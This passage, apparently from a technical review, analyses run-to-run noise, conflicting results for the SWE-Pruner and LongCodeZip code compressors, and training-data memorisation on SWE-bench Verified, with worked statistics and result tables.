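Most of the gains and losses in this field are a few issues out of 500, and most studies ran each method once. Sam-Bodden's two identical runs give one estimate of chance variation. They disagreed on 6 of 70 issues, or about 9%, even though both used temperature 0, at which the model should always choose the most probable next token. Four issues changed from pass to fail and two from fail to pass, so the totals differed by two.

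On 500 issues, a 9% rate means about 45 changed outcomes. If each is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and they are independent, the difference *D* between the two totals averages zero and has a standard deviation of

$$\text{SD}(D) = \sqrt{500 \times 0.09} = \sqrt{45} \approx 6.7$$

A difference of at least seven issues in either direction would then arise by chance about 30% of the time, so SWE-Pruner's gain of seven with Claude could easily be due to chance. SWEzze's gain of 23 with GPT-5.2 is probably not, because a difference that large is 3.4 standard deviations from zero and would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons.

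The calculation depends on a rate estimated from only six changes. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%, which would put the standard deviation between about 4.5 and 9. Sam-Bodden's issues were also unusual, since each required changes to more than one file, and the model had to answer in one pass. At 18.9%, the highest rate found in the tests of newer issues mentioned earlier, the standard deviation would be 9.7. SWEzze's gain of 23 would then be 2.4 standard deviations from zero, less impressive but still unlikely to be chance. Its gains with all three models add up to 55 issues out of 1,500, which is 4.7 standard deviations at the lower rate and 3.3 at the higher one. (This covers only variation between runs on the same issues. Whether the gain would carry over to other projects is a separate question.)

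Agents can vary more, because an early difference can affect every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of twelve configurations. The best and worst runs of each configuration were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart. Runs of the same agent on the same issue often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to rounding and to the way servers process many requests in parallel.

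The standard deviation of a single score was 0.7 to 1.8 points, or 3.5 to 9 issues. The standard deviation of the difference between two runs is √2 times as large, roughly 5 to 13 issues, and Sam-Bodden's figure is near the low end of that range. Researchers would need to average 2 to 13 runs of each method to distinguish a true gain of seven issues from chance with reasonable confidence. Neither scaffold shortened the agent's history, so the scores of agents with a compressor could vary by a different amount.

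The noise also affects the sample of 30 failures. If 9% of outcomes change between runs, about 22 of 500 issues would pass with the full code and fail with the condensed code even if condensing had no effect. Some of the 30 may have failed by chance in this way, and someone looking for a cause in a failed patch will usually find one. A second run with the full code would have shown which issues GPT-5.2 could fix consistently.

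### SWE-Pruner and LongCodeZip in two studies

Results for the same compressor differ between studies. The table shows the change in resolved issues compared with no compression.

| Compressor | Agent test by SWE-Pruner's developers | Agentless test by SWEzze's developers |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pruner | +7 (Claude Sonnet 4.5), +6 (GLM-4.6), of 500 | −6 (DeepSeek-V3.2), −8 (Qwen3-Coder-Next), +4 (GPT-5.2), of 500 |
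| LongCodeZip | −4 of 50 | −1 (DeepSeek-V3.2), −1 (Qwen3-Coder-Next), +18 (GPT-5.2), of 500 |

SWE-Pruner looks helpful in the agent and slightly harmful in the pipeline, and LongCodeZip shows the opposite pattern. SWE-Pruner may have done worse in the pipeline because it had no fresh question for each read and had to work from the issue description and the fault location. Jia and colleagues report that with DeepSeek these two texts used up much of the space available for SWE-Pruner's hint. LongCodeZip may have done better in the pipeline because it could not damage the code to be edited, whereas in the agent test a bad cut could remove lines the agent was about to change.

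The differences between these results may be due to noise as much as to the settings. Each of SWE-Pruner's five results is a change of fewer than ten issues. Together they amount to a gain of 13 out of 1,000 in the agent and a loss of 10 out of 1,500 in the pipeline, and either total could easily be chance. The simplest explanation is that SWE-Pruner has little effect on the number of fixes in either setting. LongCodeZip's loss of four out of 50 is between 1 and 2.5 standard deviations, using the figures for agents. Its gain of 18 with GPT-5.2 is the hardest to attribute to chance, at 2.7 standard deviations for a 9% rate of change and 1.9 for the higher rate, but the other two models showed no gain.

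Each new compressor came first in its own developers' comparison. Developers know how to set up their own tool and tend to choose tests that suit it. No one has yet run a comparable test of SWEzze in an agent with settings chosen by someone other than its developers.

### Fixes that models may remember

Almost all of these results come from SWE-bench Verified, whose issues and fixes have been public for years. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and each reproduced the reference fix or details of the issue text for some tasks. Given a short excerpt from one task description, GPT-5.2 named the class and method to change and wrote the exact new condition.

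A model's memory can supply part of a fix that is missing from the prompt. In one Django issue, the hidden tests need a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and it passed. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In Jia and colleagues' test, the same model did almost as well without supporting code as with it.

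The benchmark has faulty tests too. OpenAI audited 138 issues that an earlier model often failed and found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). On those issues, a correct patch may fail regardless of how the context was compressed.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested how much agents depend on familiarity with a project. Before showing the models any code, they revealed each issue a little at a time and had experts check the models' answers for details that the prompt had not yet given. Every model showed signs of remembering more than 65% of the issues, and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests for more than 18%. They then disguised the projects by renaming files, classes and functions, reordering definitions, and rewriting the code around the fix without changing its behavior. They ran the agent in mini-SWE-agent.

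| Model | Resolved, original | Resolved, disguised | Steps, original | Steps, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 20.5 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.3 | 19.8 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 46.2 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite (300 issues) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 51.0 | 92.4 |

For the two models with a published breakdown, more than 80% of the extra steps went into exploring the project. Renaming caused most of the damage, but the loss of familiar names may not be the only reason. Changing `QuerySet` to `LedgerSuite` also removes a meaningful name, and misleading names make code harder for anyone to read. Chen and colleagues checked this by disguising 110 issues that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini, and its resolve rate stayed at 17.27%. That supports the memory explanation, but 17.27% is only 19 issues. A proportional drop like the one in the table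 would be four or five issues, which a test of this size could miss.

Other evidence suggests that training-data contamination inflates scores less than it used to. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) identified issues whose fixes were probably in a model's training data. Excluding them lowered the ten best systems' resolve rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than a fifth. The effect fell from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that newer models generalise better.

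Memory makes context look less necessary than it is. If a model remembers a fix, it will pass with the full code, with a condensed version or with nothing, so the issue reveals nothing about the compressor. Suppose a share *m* of the issues are like this and the rest are typical of unfamiliar code. The measured effect of context is then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (1 - m)\,\Delta_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

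If *m* is 18%, the four extra fixes that GPT-5.2 gained from the full context would correspond to about five on unfamiliar code. If *m* is 65%, which is surely too high because much of that recall was only partial, they would correspond to about eleven. Memory could therefore hide a moderate benefit from supporting code in that test, but probably not a very large one. It could also hide harm from surplus code, so it is unlikely to have created SWEzze's gain over the full context and may have made that gain look smaller.

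The greater risk is that a compressor looks safe on this benchmark only because the model can recall what the compressor removed. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that an agent in an unfamiliar project would also read far more, so a compressor would have more unneeded text to remove and more chances to remove something the agent needs.
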